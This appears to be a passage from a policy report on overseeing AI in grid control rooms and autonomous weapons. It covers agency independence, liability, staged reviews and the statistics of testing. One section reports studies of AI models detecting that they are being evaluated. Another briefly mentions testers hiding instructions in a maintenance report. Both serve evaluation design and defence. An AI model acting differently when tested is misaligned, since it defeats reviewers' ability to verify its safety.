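Fees make the companies that profit from a technology pay for its oversight, and the revenue grows with the number of applications. But fees also give the body a reason to keep applicants happy, particularly if a company can choose between several auditors. A yearly appropriation removes that problem, but it lets a hostile Congress shrink the body without changing its legal powers.

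A compulsory levy on all large developers and operators is probably the best way to fund oversight of civilian AI, because what each company paid would not depend on whether the body approved its systems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, is funded in roughly this way, with public companies paying a share based on their size.

Congress can also set up permanent funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keep drawing its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for it each year. In 2025 Congress lowered the cap on what the bureau could draw from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%, so even permanent funding lasts only as long as Congress supports it. For weapons, fees would only move money around inside the Pentagon, so the body needs its own budget line that the Secretary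 of Defense cannot spend on something else.

### When one member is worried

One expert may be the only member of the body who understands a particular fault, which is a reason to let any single member force further review. But this would also cause delays. Suppose each of nine members has a 5% chance of demanding a pointless review in any given case. If they act independently, at least one will do so in about 37% of cases, but two or more will do so in only about 7%.

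Requiring two members seems the better rule. Together they could make the body answer a specific written question before it votes, but they would not gain a permanent veto. An expert who has found a real fault should be able to persuade one of eight colleagues, and a crank usually cannot. The US Supreme Court similarly lets four of its nine justices decide to hear a case that the majority would have turned down.

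### Can the president dismiss the members?

For most of the past century, a US president could dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time but not a member of an independent commission. That protection came from *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025 Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any misconduct. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

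In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the president can answer to voters for that power only if he can dismiss the officials who use it for him. Roberts concluded that the FTC uses executive power because it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in court.

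Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the Supreme Court's decision on presidential power over independent agencies "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A commissioner whom the president can fire at any time has a strong reason to approve what he wants. The majority has a point about accountability, because voters can punish a president for a bad approval but cannot vote out a commissioner. But few people choose a president for his views on technical questions about reactors.

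The court did not rule on other agencies. However, the same wording protects FERC's members from dismissal, as Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency* points out, and FERC also writes rules, judges cases and sues. Eleven former FERC commissioners had warned the court that removing the protection could make FERC partisan. Several of them also argued that agencies that set prices deserve a historical exception, according to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Kicks Humphrey's To The Curb*. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) reads the ruling as covering both FERC and the NRC. It adds that the president can now threaten dismissal to make such agencies submit major rules to the White House before adopting them.

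#### What remains of an independent agency

The Federal Reserve keeps its protection for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court treated it as a special case with roots in the country's first national banks, a history an AI body could hardly claim. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies*, the Federal Reserve's governors are also entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the president removes them.

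The court also left some room for removal protection at bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. But the president may still be able to dismiss members of an advisory board. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit let the president's dismissals stand for the time being. The judges noted that the board's law does not mention removal. They would infer protection only for a body that decides cases, and the board only analyses and advises.

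The court heard the case in November 2026. A lawyer for the two dismissed members argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause from its law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026) expects the case to matter for other agencies too (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). A future law for an AI board should at least state plainly how its members are protected from dismissal.

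The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions other tools Congress has: Senate approval of members, quorums, and supermajorities that would require support from both parties. Requiring support from both parties depends on rules that reserve seats for the minority party, and National Law Review questions whether those rules are still enforceable.

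A quorum requirement is easy to get around. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three members to act, but in August 2025 its last two members handed nearly all its powers to the chairman, who then ran it alone, as Mondaq's *No Quorum No More* describes. Emptying an advisory board is even easier, because the government can carry on without its advice. When the privacy board lost its quorum, it could no longer open or close projects, though according to The Record, staff could continue work already approved.

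If the law instead prohibited any irreversible deployment until the body voted to approve it, and barred members from delegating that vote, a president who left seats empty would delay his own projects. The Senate could also block all approvals by refusing to confirm anyone, unless members stayed until their successors took office.

An American AI body that could order a utility to keep a system switched off would almost certainly exercise executive power under the ruling. Refusing the armed forces a weapon is even closer to the president's own role. Congress therefore probably cannot protect the body's members from dismissal by the president, though it can require them to vote on decisions and publish them with reasons.

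### A body under a legislature, or under foreign law

GAO avoids most of this problem because it works for Congress. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law, so GAO could not issue licences for AI. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel a government decision without passing a law.

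Congress could still pass a law forbidding a new kind of autonomous weapon until 60 days after GAO receives the evidence, and giving GAO those 60 days to report. The ban would end on schedule even if GAO missed its deadline, so GAO would not hold a veto. Congress could use the 60 days to cut off the weapon's funding.

Germany's parliament elects a commissioner for the armed forces who can demand documents from the defence ministry, visit military units without warning and hear complaints directly from soldiers. The commissioner cannot give orders but reports to parliament every year. The defence minister can refuse access to secrets only for compelling reasons. An AI specialist in such an office could learn from soldiers how a weapon behaves in practice, which test results may not show.

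European law also protects some national bodies from their own governments. Under a 2019 EU directive, board members of a country's electricity regulator serve for five to seven years, and a government may remove them early only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job or are guilty of misconduct. FERC has probably lost a similar protection. Courts can enforce such rules, but slowly. At the start of 2012, Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then his successor had been in office for more than two years.

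Foreign pressure offers an American body less protection. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed privacy board members, told Just Security that Europeans were worried because the agreement on sending personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board. In September 2025 an EU court upheld the agreement anyway, judging it on the facts as they stood in 2023, before the dismissals. Foreign buyers could put similar pressure on an AI company by refusing systems from a country whose reviewers had lost their independence, but they would have to be willing to do without those systems.

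### How the body answers for its own decisions

Members of an independent body can also be lazy, timid or wrong, so they too need supervision. The simplest check is to require a written explanation for every decision, with any dissent attached. It should state what evidence persuaded the majority and what would change their minds. If the system later fails, investigators can then see whether the body missed something or knowingly accepted the risk. Publishing these explanations need not make members timid, since the reactor committee still criticises designs in its public letters.

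The oversight body should get written replies to its advice, as the reactor and nuclear-plant bodies do, and should itself reply in writing to an engineer, a soldier or a town that warns it about a system. Otherwise it could ignore a warning as easily as Boeing's managers did.

American courts can overturn an agency's final decision if it is arbitrary or ignores important evidence, but they generally cannot review advice and seldom question military judgments. Access to the courts is also unequal, because a developer that loses an approval has an obvious injury and can afford lawyers, while people who fear a future blackout may struggle to show that they have been harmed. Unless those people have a right to sue, the threat of a lawsuit would push the body towards approval.

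Fear of blame may instead make the body too cautious. If a system it approved kills someone, the public learns about it, but few people notice when a system it refused would have prevented a blackout. Legislators should therefore ask about refusals and delays as well as accidents. At a yearly hearing, they could compare how long reviews took, how often the body refused a system and what happened to the systems it approved.

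Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and waste inside US agencies, could examine the body's conflicts of interest and whether it follows its own rules. They too depend on the president. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Secret decisions need a public version. A 2015 law requires the US government to publish the surveillance court's important opinions with secrets removed or, if that is impossible, a summary. For the tank-hunting drone, a summary could give the general type of weapon, the kind of area where forces may use it, the number of votes against and whether anyone waived a review, but not how the sensors work. Cleared staff in Congress should compare each summary with the full decision, since the people who write it have reasons to make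 themselves look good.

### Does anyone remain responsible?

All these checks assume that somebody can take the blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this assumption. We hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so blaming them seems unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless.

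Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills a farmer. The programmers may have warned the army that such mistakes were possible. The commander launched the drone lawfully and did not choose the tractor. The drone cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

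The argument is weakest in the case of the commander. She could not foresee the attack on this farmer, but she may well have known that the drone sometimes hits tractors, and she chose to send it where people farm. We hold drivers responsible for speeding past a school even though they cannot predict which child will step out. Marcus Schulzke makes a broader version of this reply in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), dividing responsibility among the developers and the chain of command.

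Existing law only partly supports holding commanders responsible for what drones do. Under the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes by her forces if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But a drone has no intentions, so it commits no crime that she could be held responsible for. Prosecutors would have to show that her own decision to launch it was criminal, which is difficult if she made an honest mistake.

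There would still be deaths for which nobody deserves blame, as when a well-tested drone fails in a way that no reasonable person expected. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), but argue that what matters is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments therefore have a duty to regulate its design. If they are right, an oversight body fills much of this gap in responsibility, because its members decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and can answer for that decision.

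The law can also require someone to pay compensation without being guilty. American reactor owners must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a common fund. Utilities that use AI to control the grid could do the same. For weapons, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states compensate people harmed by serious violations of the law of war, even when no individual has committed a crime. Money may not satisfy a family that wants to know who killed their father, but under present law they may not get even that.

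Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system he had little control over. A control-room employee with four seconds to stop the software would be easy to blame.

#### Does approval protect the developer or the commander?

A developer may hope that official approval will protect it in court, and sometimes it does. In 1983 an American marine drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions hold:

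1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The third condition suits AI because a company that hides a bad test result loses its protection. The first is harder to apply because nobody can write precise specifications for everything a learned model will do. A vague approval should not excuse a fault that the reviewers never considered.

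Victims may not be able to sue the government either. In 1984 the Supreme Court blocked lawsuits over aircraft that the FAA had certified after only spot checks, because Congress had protected policy choices such as the decision to rely on spot checks. If the law also protected a body whose approval shielded companies from lawsuits, the victims of a badly reviewed system would have nobody to sue.

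European law gives companies less protection. For products sold after 9 December 2026, EU liability rules treat software as a product, and a company that followed the regulations can still be liable for a defect unless the regulations required that defect.

A commander might use an approval as an excuse too. When the American founders debated whether to give the president a council, Charles Pinckney predicted that a president with a weak one would "shelter himself under their sanction", a remark that Roberts quoted in the Slaughter ruling. An approval should therefore state what it covers. If the body approves the drone for open desert and a commander sends it into farmland, she alone is responsible. If she stays within the approved conditions and has no reason to expect trouble, she should be able to rely on the reviewers' judgment. The body's decision should name the reviewers, at least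 in the classified version, so that investigators know whom to ask.

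## What an extended review should involve

The table sets out a nine-stage procedure for an oversight body reviewing the control-room AI. None of the bodies that review reactors, aircraft or weapons uses all nine stages in this form, but most of the stages have a precedent in their work.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger and scope | A description of what the software can switch, and where | A decision to review, and a list of the uses under review |
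| 2. Safety case | Evidence from the developer and the utility | A written argument, with its assumptions and unresolved hazards |
| 3. Independent challenge | The safety case and the raw data behind it | Written objections, with the developer's replies |
| 4. Testing and attack | The exact version the utility wants to use | A record of failures, and an upper limit on the failure rate |
| 5. Spreading failures | Maps of the systems that depend on the grid | A list of possible chain reactions and a barrier against each |
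| 6. Trial | The software in a real control room | A comparison with the staff's decisions, and timed shutdown drills |
| 7. Decision | The results of stages 1 to 6 | A refusal, or an approval with conditions and an expiry date |
| 8. Monitoring | Logs, faults and near misses | Warnings, repairs or a suspension |
| 9. Renewed review | Changes to the model or its setting | A new decision |

### Trigger and scope

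The review begins when the utility declares that its software can operate switches without an operator's approval. An inspector can confirm this from the software's permissions, but a utility might design the system to avoid review. It could give an operator four seconds to object before each command goes through, or have one program recommend actions and another carry out every recommendation. The rule should treat software as acting alone if its commands go through unless someone stops them, and should cover everything between the sensors and the switches. CISA and its partner agencies advise infrastructure operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and whatever relies on them, which would help reviewers decide what counts as part of the system.

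A utility might also get approval to use the software in one rural district and then extend it to a city. To prevent this, the body should list the places and actions it has agreed to consider and treat everything else as unapproved.

### The safety case

The developer and the utility should write the safety case together, because the developer knows how the model fails and the utility knows the network. For each hazard, such as the software cutting power to a hospital whose generators are out of order, they should state what prevents the harm, what evidence they have and what they are assuming.

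A long and expensive safety case can still be bad. The Nimrod's took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists faults that Haddon-Cave found in many of the ministry's safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and too little attention to major hazards. A short summary that gives the worst hazards first and the number still unresolved would make these faults harder to hide. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" to encourage their authors to look for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014).

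It is uncertain how much safety cases prevent accidents. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that major accidents are too rare to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other factors. It also argues that a critical paper on the subject gave too much space to the Nimrod and too little to researchers who had found benefits. Even without better evidence, a written argument is useful because it gives other engineers something specific to challenge.

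### Independent challenge

A separate team should then try to show that the safety case is wrong. It should concentrate on the assumptions, because the chance that an argument is flawed can matter more than the risk it calculates, as in the collider reviews. The team needs the raw test results, including failed runs, and the right to question the developer's engineers without their managers present. With that access, a team reviewing the 737 MAX might have learned of the test pilot's slow response to MCAS. The developer should answer each objection in writing, and the oversight body should read both sides.

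A team that receives 2,000 pages two weeks before the vote will probably do little more than correct the wording. The oversight body can test how well the team challenges the material by planting errors in the team's copy. If the team finds six out of 10 planted errors, it may be catching about 60% of the real ones too, though real errors are often harder to spot.

### What failure-free tests can prove

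Suppose the software fails in a fraction p of emergencies. The chance that it handles n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications and might conclude there was no risk. As with the runway detector, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4.7 million trials in total.

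A grid with 20 serious emergencies a year would take 150,000 years to produce three million. A simulator could run that many in about two days if each took a minute and 1,000 computers shared the work, but the result would apply only to simulated emergencies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that finding no failures in one set of cases puts no limit on failures in a different set unless something links the two. Engineers who build their simulator from past storms may leave out the kind of storm that causes the next blackout.

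Simulated cases also tend to resemble one another. If engineers make 25 versions of each storm and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, three million cases provide only about as much information as 880,000 independent ones, by a standard correction that Kaur uses. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a nuclear plant's safety-protection system and found that assuming independent tests can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

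Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to less than 0.1% after six. They calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the program had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

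#### AI that changes

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more tests. The failure rate of an AI that keeps learning from the grid can change every day. A model that engineers retrain once a month stays constant in between, but each new version starts with no test record. Earlier results count only if reviewers have good reason to believe that they still apply.

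#### AI that recognises tests

A test also proves little if the system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 AI models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, each model would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. The records came from chats and coding sessions, and the models were asked directly, so the study does not show how often a model would notice a test without being asked, or act on it.

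Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own new model, acknowledges that finding none is not evidence that the model is unaware of the test.

One remedy is to build tests from real events. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it did in normal use. The method's forecasts of misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after release. But for one kind of misbehaviour, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the model's working environment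 closely enough.

A utility could replay its own control-room records in the same way. A small network trained only on voltages is unlikely to deliberately distinguish a test from real use, but an agent built on a large language model might. Replay works well for the software's first decision. But if the software would have cut off a different district than staff did, the records can't show how the grid would have responded after that.

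### Attack by outside testers

Outside testers should also try to make the software fail, for example by feeding it false sensor readings or hiding instructions in a maintenance report. Unlike ordinary test cases, testers can adapt to what they find. A clean result from a weak team is very little evidence that the software is sound, so the body should first test each team on copies with planted weaknesses and on copies it believes are sound.

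If a team breaks 90% of the weak copies and 10% of the sound ones, then fails to break the real software, the odds that the software is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, according to Kaur's formula. If the team had broken 85% of the sound copies instead of 10%, the same failure would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but the formula gives more weight to careful testing than to a large number of attempts. A hundred attempts that each build on the last count as one trial.

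### Failures that spread

Reviewers next need to know which other systems fail when the power goes out. In February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to many customers during a severe freeze to save the grid. Some of those customers were gas facilities that supplied power stations, so the cuts made the shortage worse. Control-room software could make the same mistake in seconds. CISA and its partners warn that AI can make cascading failures more likely by linking actions more tightly.

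The utility should therefore work out with the gas supplier, the water company, the phone networks and the hospitals what each would lose. For each chain of failures, the reviewers should look for a barrier that does not depend on the AI. For example, a gas compressor station could be on a circuit that the software cannot switch. The software could also need an operator's approval to disconnect more than, say, 200 megawatts in total. That cap might prevent it from stopping a very large cascade, so the grid's conventional protective relays must still be able to act.

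This stage achieves little if the analysis covers only the utility's own property or only one failure at a time. Neighbouring utilities may use the same model, and two copies could each respond to a shortage by drawing power from the other's utility.

### A trial with the AI switched off

Engineers should first connect the software to real controllers and a simulated grid. The software can then run in the control room for a year, giving advice while the staff make every decision. If there were 20 emergencies that year and it gave no bad advice, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in emergencies would still be about 14%. The trial is therefore more useful for finding problems that nobody put in the simulator, such as a sensor that freezes or an alarm that operators misread, than for estimating the failure rate.

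The staff must also show that they can manage without the AI. After practising on a simulator, they should run the network by hand for a full shift. The AI should be switched off without warning, with conventional protection still working. Reviewers would time how long staff take to understand the state of the network. If staff need 15 minutes and an overload could spread in five, the utility needs more automatic protection or must give the AI less to do.

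The reviewers should choose the date of the drill, because a utility can easily pass one held on a mild Sunday night with extra staff on duty. They should also repeat the drill every year. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, notes that when people are less involved in decisions, they can understand less about how AI affects the grid.

### A decision that expires

The body then votes. Under Kaur's decision rule, if approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the body should approve only when the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1:100. If the odds started even, two clean attacks by independent teams like the good one above would reduce them to 1:81, and a third to 1:729. Ordinary tests are much less efficient. If the failure rate were either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, it would take about 92,000 clean tests to reduce the odds of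 the higher rate from even to 1:100.

The starting odds are a judgment, and members may disagree about them, so the written decision should state the assumptions next to the result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that people may mistake them for unconditional claims of safety.

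An approval should specify the exact version of the software, the area where it may act and the most power it may disconnect. Each condition should have a named person responsible for it and a date for checking it. The approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, and the utility should then apply again with new evidence. If the utility does not reapply, the software should go back to only giving advice. This is safer than a sudden shutdown, and the yearly drills will have prepared staff to work this way.

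### Monitoring and renewed review

After approval, the utility sends the body its logs and reports of near misses. CISA and its partners recommend recording the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from an operator's. They also recommend setting performance limits beyond which control returns to a non-AI system. The body should agree on those limits with the utility before the system starts, because a utility that depends on the software will be tempted to loosen them later. Monitoring is useless if nobody has time to read the logs, so the body should examine a random sample and publish how many it checked.

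A full review should start again when:

- the software gains new permissions or moves to a new area;
- the grid around it changes a great deal, for example because a large data centre connects;
- the utility cuts its control-room staff;
- a serious accident or near miss contradicts the safety case;
- the model's decisions have changed by more than a set amount.

The last condition deals with small updates that add up. The body could keep 10,000 secret test situations and run each new version on them. Suppose every monthly update changes the decision in 1% of situations, chosen at random. Each version would look almost the same as the one before, but after a year about 11% of decisions would differ from those of the approved version. The body should therefore always compare new versions with the approved one. If more than, say, 2% of decisions differ, the utility would have to apply again.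 A smaller change should also require a new application if it affects how hospitals are treated, because the percentage gives every situation equal weight.

### How long a delay is worth

During the review, customers go without whatever good the AI would do. Suppose a bad deployment has probability p and would cause a loss L, and the review catches a share d of bad systems. The review then prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, and the delay is worthwhile if it causes a smaller loss than that.

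If deploying an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss, a review that catches half of bad systems is worth $250 million. If the AI would bring $100 million a year in benefits, the review could delay it for up to 2.5 years before the lost benefits exceeded that amount. The official investigation of the 2003 blackout estimated that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss would mean something much worse, such as the destruction of many large transformers.

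| Chance of a bad deployment | Share caught | Loss | Yearly benefit | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | $50 billion | $100 million | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 50% | $50 billion | $100 million | 12.5 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | $50 billion | $100 million | 3 months |
| 1% | 10% | $50 billion | $100 million | 6 months |
| 1% | 50% | $10 billion | $100 million | 6 months |
| 1% | 50% | $50 billion | $1 billion | 3 months |

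Nobody knows the chance of a bad deployment to within a factor of 10, so the formula cannot set a precise deadline. It can still expose a poor argument, such as a claim that two weeks of review is enough when a $50 billion loss is possible.

Delay can also do harm. If the AI would prevent blackouts that cost customers $150 million a year, and the $100 million does not already include this, each year of waiting costs $250 million and the longest worthwhile delay falls from 2.5 years to one. Delay may also lead to deaths, which people calling for more review should count as carefully as the deaths an error might cause.

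The best delay is shorter than the longest worthwhile one, because a review usually finds the obvious problems early. Suppose the first six months would catch 40% of bad systems and the next two years another 10%. The first six months would cost $50 million in lost benefits and prevent an expected loss of $200 million. The next two years would cost $200 million and prevent an expected loss of only $50 million. The body should stop after six months unless it has a specific question that more time would answer.

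#### The option value of waiting

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher argued for keeping options open when deciding whether to develop a wild area whose value in its natural state is not yet known. They showed that waiting to learn more can be worthwhile, even for someone who does not mind taking risks, because a government can still build later but cannot restore the wilderness once it has built.

Suppose the grid AI would bring benefits of $1 billion over 10 years, again with a 1% chance of a $50 billion loss. Switching it on today has an expected value of $500 million. A one-year review that catches half of bad systems raises the expected value to about $645 million, even after the loss of a year's benefits.

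Waiting has this value only if the body learns something that could change its decision. The body learns nothing while an application sits in a queue for a year. The value of waiting also depends on how irreversible the harm would be. If operators could stop a faulty system after a loss of only $50 million, the expected loss would be $500,000, and the utility should start at once and learn from experience.

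### Will rivals wait?

The common objection that careful organisations lose to careless ones is weak for the grid, because most companies that run power lines have a local monopoly and do not lose customers by waiting. Software developers do compete, but every developer selling to the same grid would face the same review.

The objection is much stronger for the tank-hunting drone. If enemy drones are killing soldiers every week, the cost of delay might be $5 billion a year, and a review worth $250 million would justify a delay of only 18 days. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo treats delay as an operational risk for this reason. But an enemy's haste does not make the army's drone more reliable. If both sides drop their reviews because each expects the other to, soldiers and civilians will face two sets of badly tested weapons.

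An armed service that makes this argument should have to name the rival and explain how soon it could field such a weapon and what difference a few months would make. Members with security clearances can check the intelligence. They can also do much of the work before a crisis, by preparing test ranges and agreeing on standards for the kinds of weapon the service is likely to want.

### Do models change faster than reviews?

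A developer may replace a model several times during an 18-month review. If the newer model is safer, the review has kept a less safe one in use. But much of the work does not depend on the version. The map of gas stations and hospitals, the protective relays and most of the shutdown drills can be used again, so reviewers would mainly have to repeat the tests and attacks. A utility can also keep an approved version for years, as airlines do, if the developer agrees to continue fixing its security faults.

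Interim approval can provide some of the AI's benefits before the review ends. The utility could use the AI's advice from early in the review, and later let it make changes that operators can quickly undo, such as rerouting power while there is plenty of spare capacity. The AI could not disconnect customers until the full review was over. Staff may start to accept every recommendation, which would put the software in control without approval. To check for this, supervisors could occasionally insert bad advice in a simulator session and see whether anyone rejects it.

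A time limit would also discourage an oversight body from putting off hard decisions. If the body misses the deadline, it would be better to continue the interim approval and make the body explain the delay publicly than to approve or refuse the application automatically. Automatic approval would reward a developer for submitting a confusing application, and automatic refusal would give the body no reason to hurry. The clock should stop while the applicant owes evidence. Unlike the 18-month limit on reactor licensing, the rule should also allow one extension when a new design raises a question that nobody could have answered earlier, as long as the body names the experiment that would answer it.

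### Waivers for emergencies

Sometimes even interim approval will be too slow. Suppose an ice storm has brought down power lines and kept half of a utility's operators at home. The utility wants to let the AI restore power by itself, though the review is only half finished. Refusing could leave people without heat, so the law should allow a waiver. It should also set limits:

- An official outside the utility grants the waiver and gives the reasons in writing.
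- It covers one system, one area and one emergency.
- It expires after 14 days, and only a more senior official can renew it, once.
- The legislature learns of it within 48 hours, in secret if necessary.
- The review continues, and the utility reports afterwards on everything the AI did.

These limits are stricter than those on the Pentagon's waivers. Notice within 48 hours is realistic because the official has already written down the reasons.

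A waiver should remove only the parts of the review that take too long. The off switch, the logs and the relays that protect transformers should stay in place, because they cause no delay once installed. In the ice storm, the official might let the AI reconnect districts but still require an operator's approval to disconnect one. A utility that asks for a third waiver within a year probably needs more operators.
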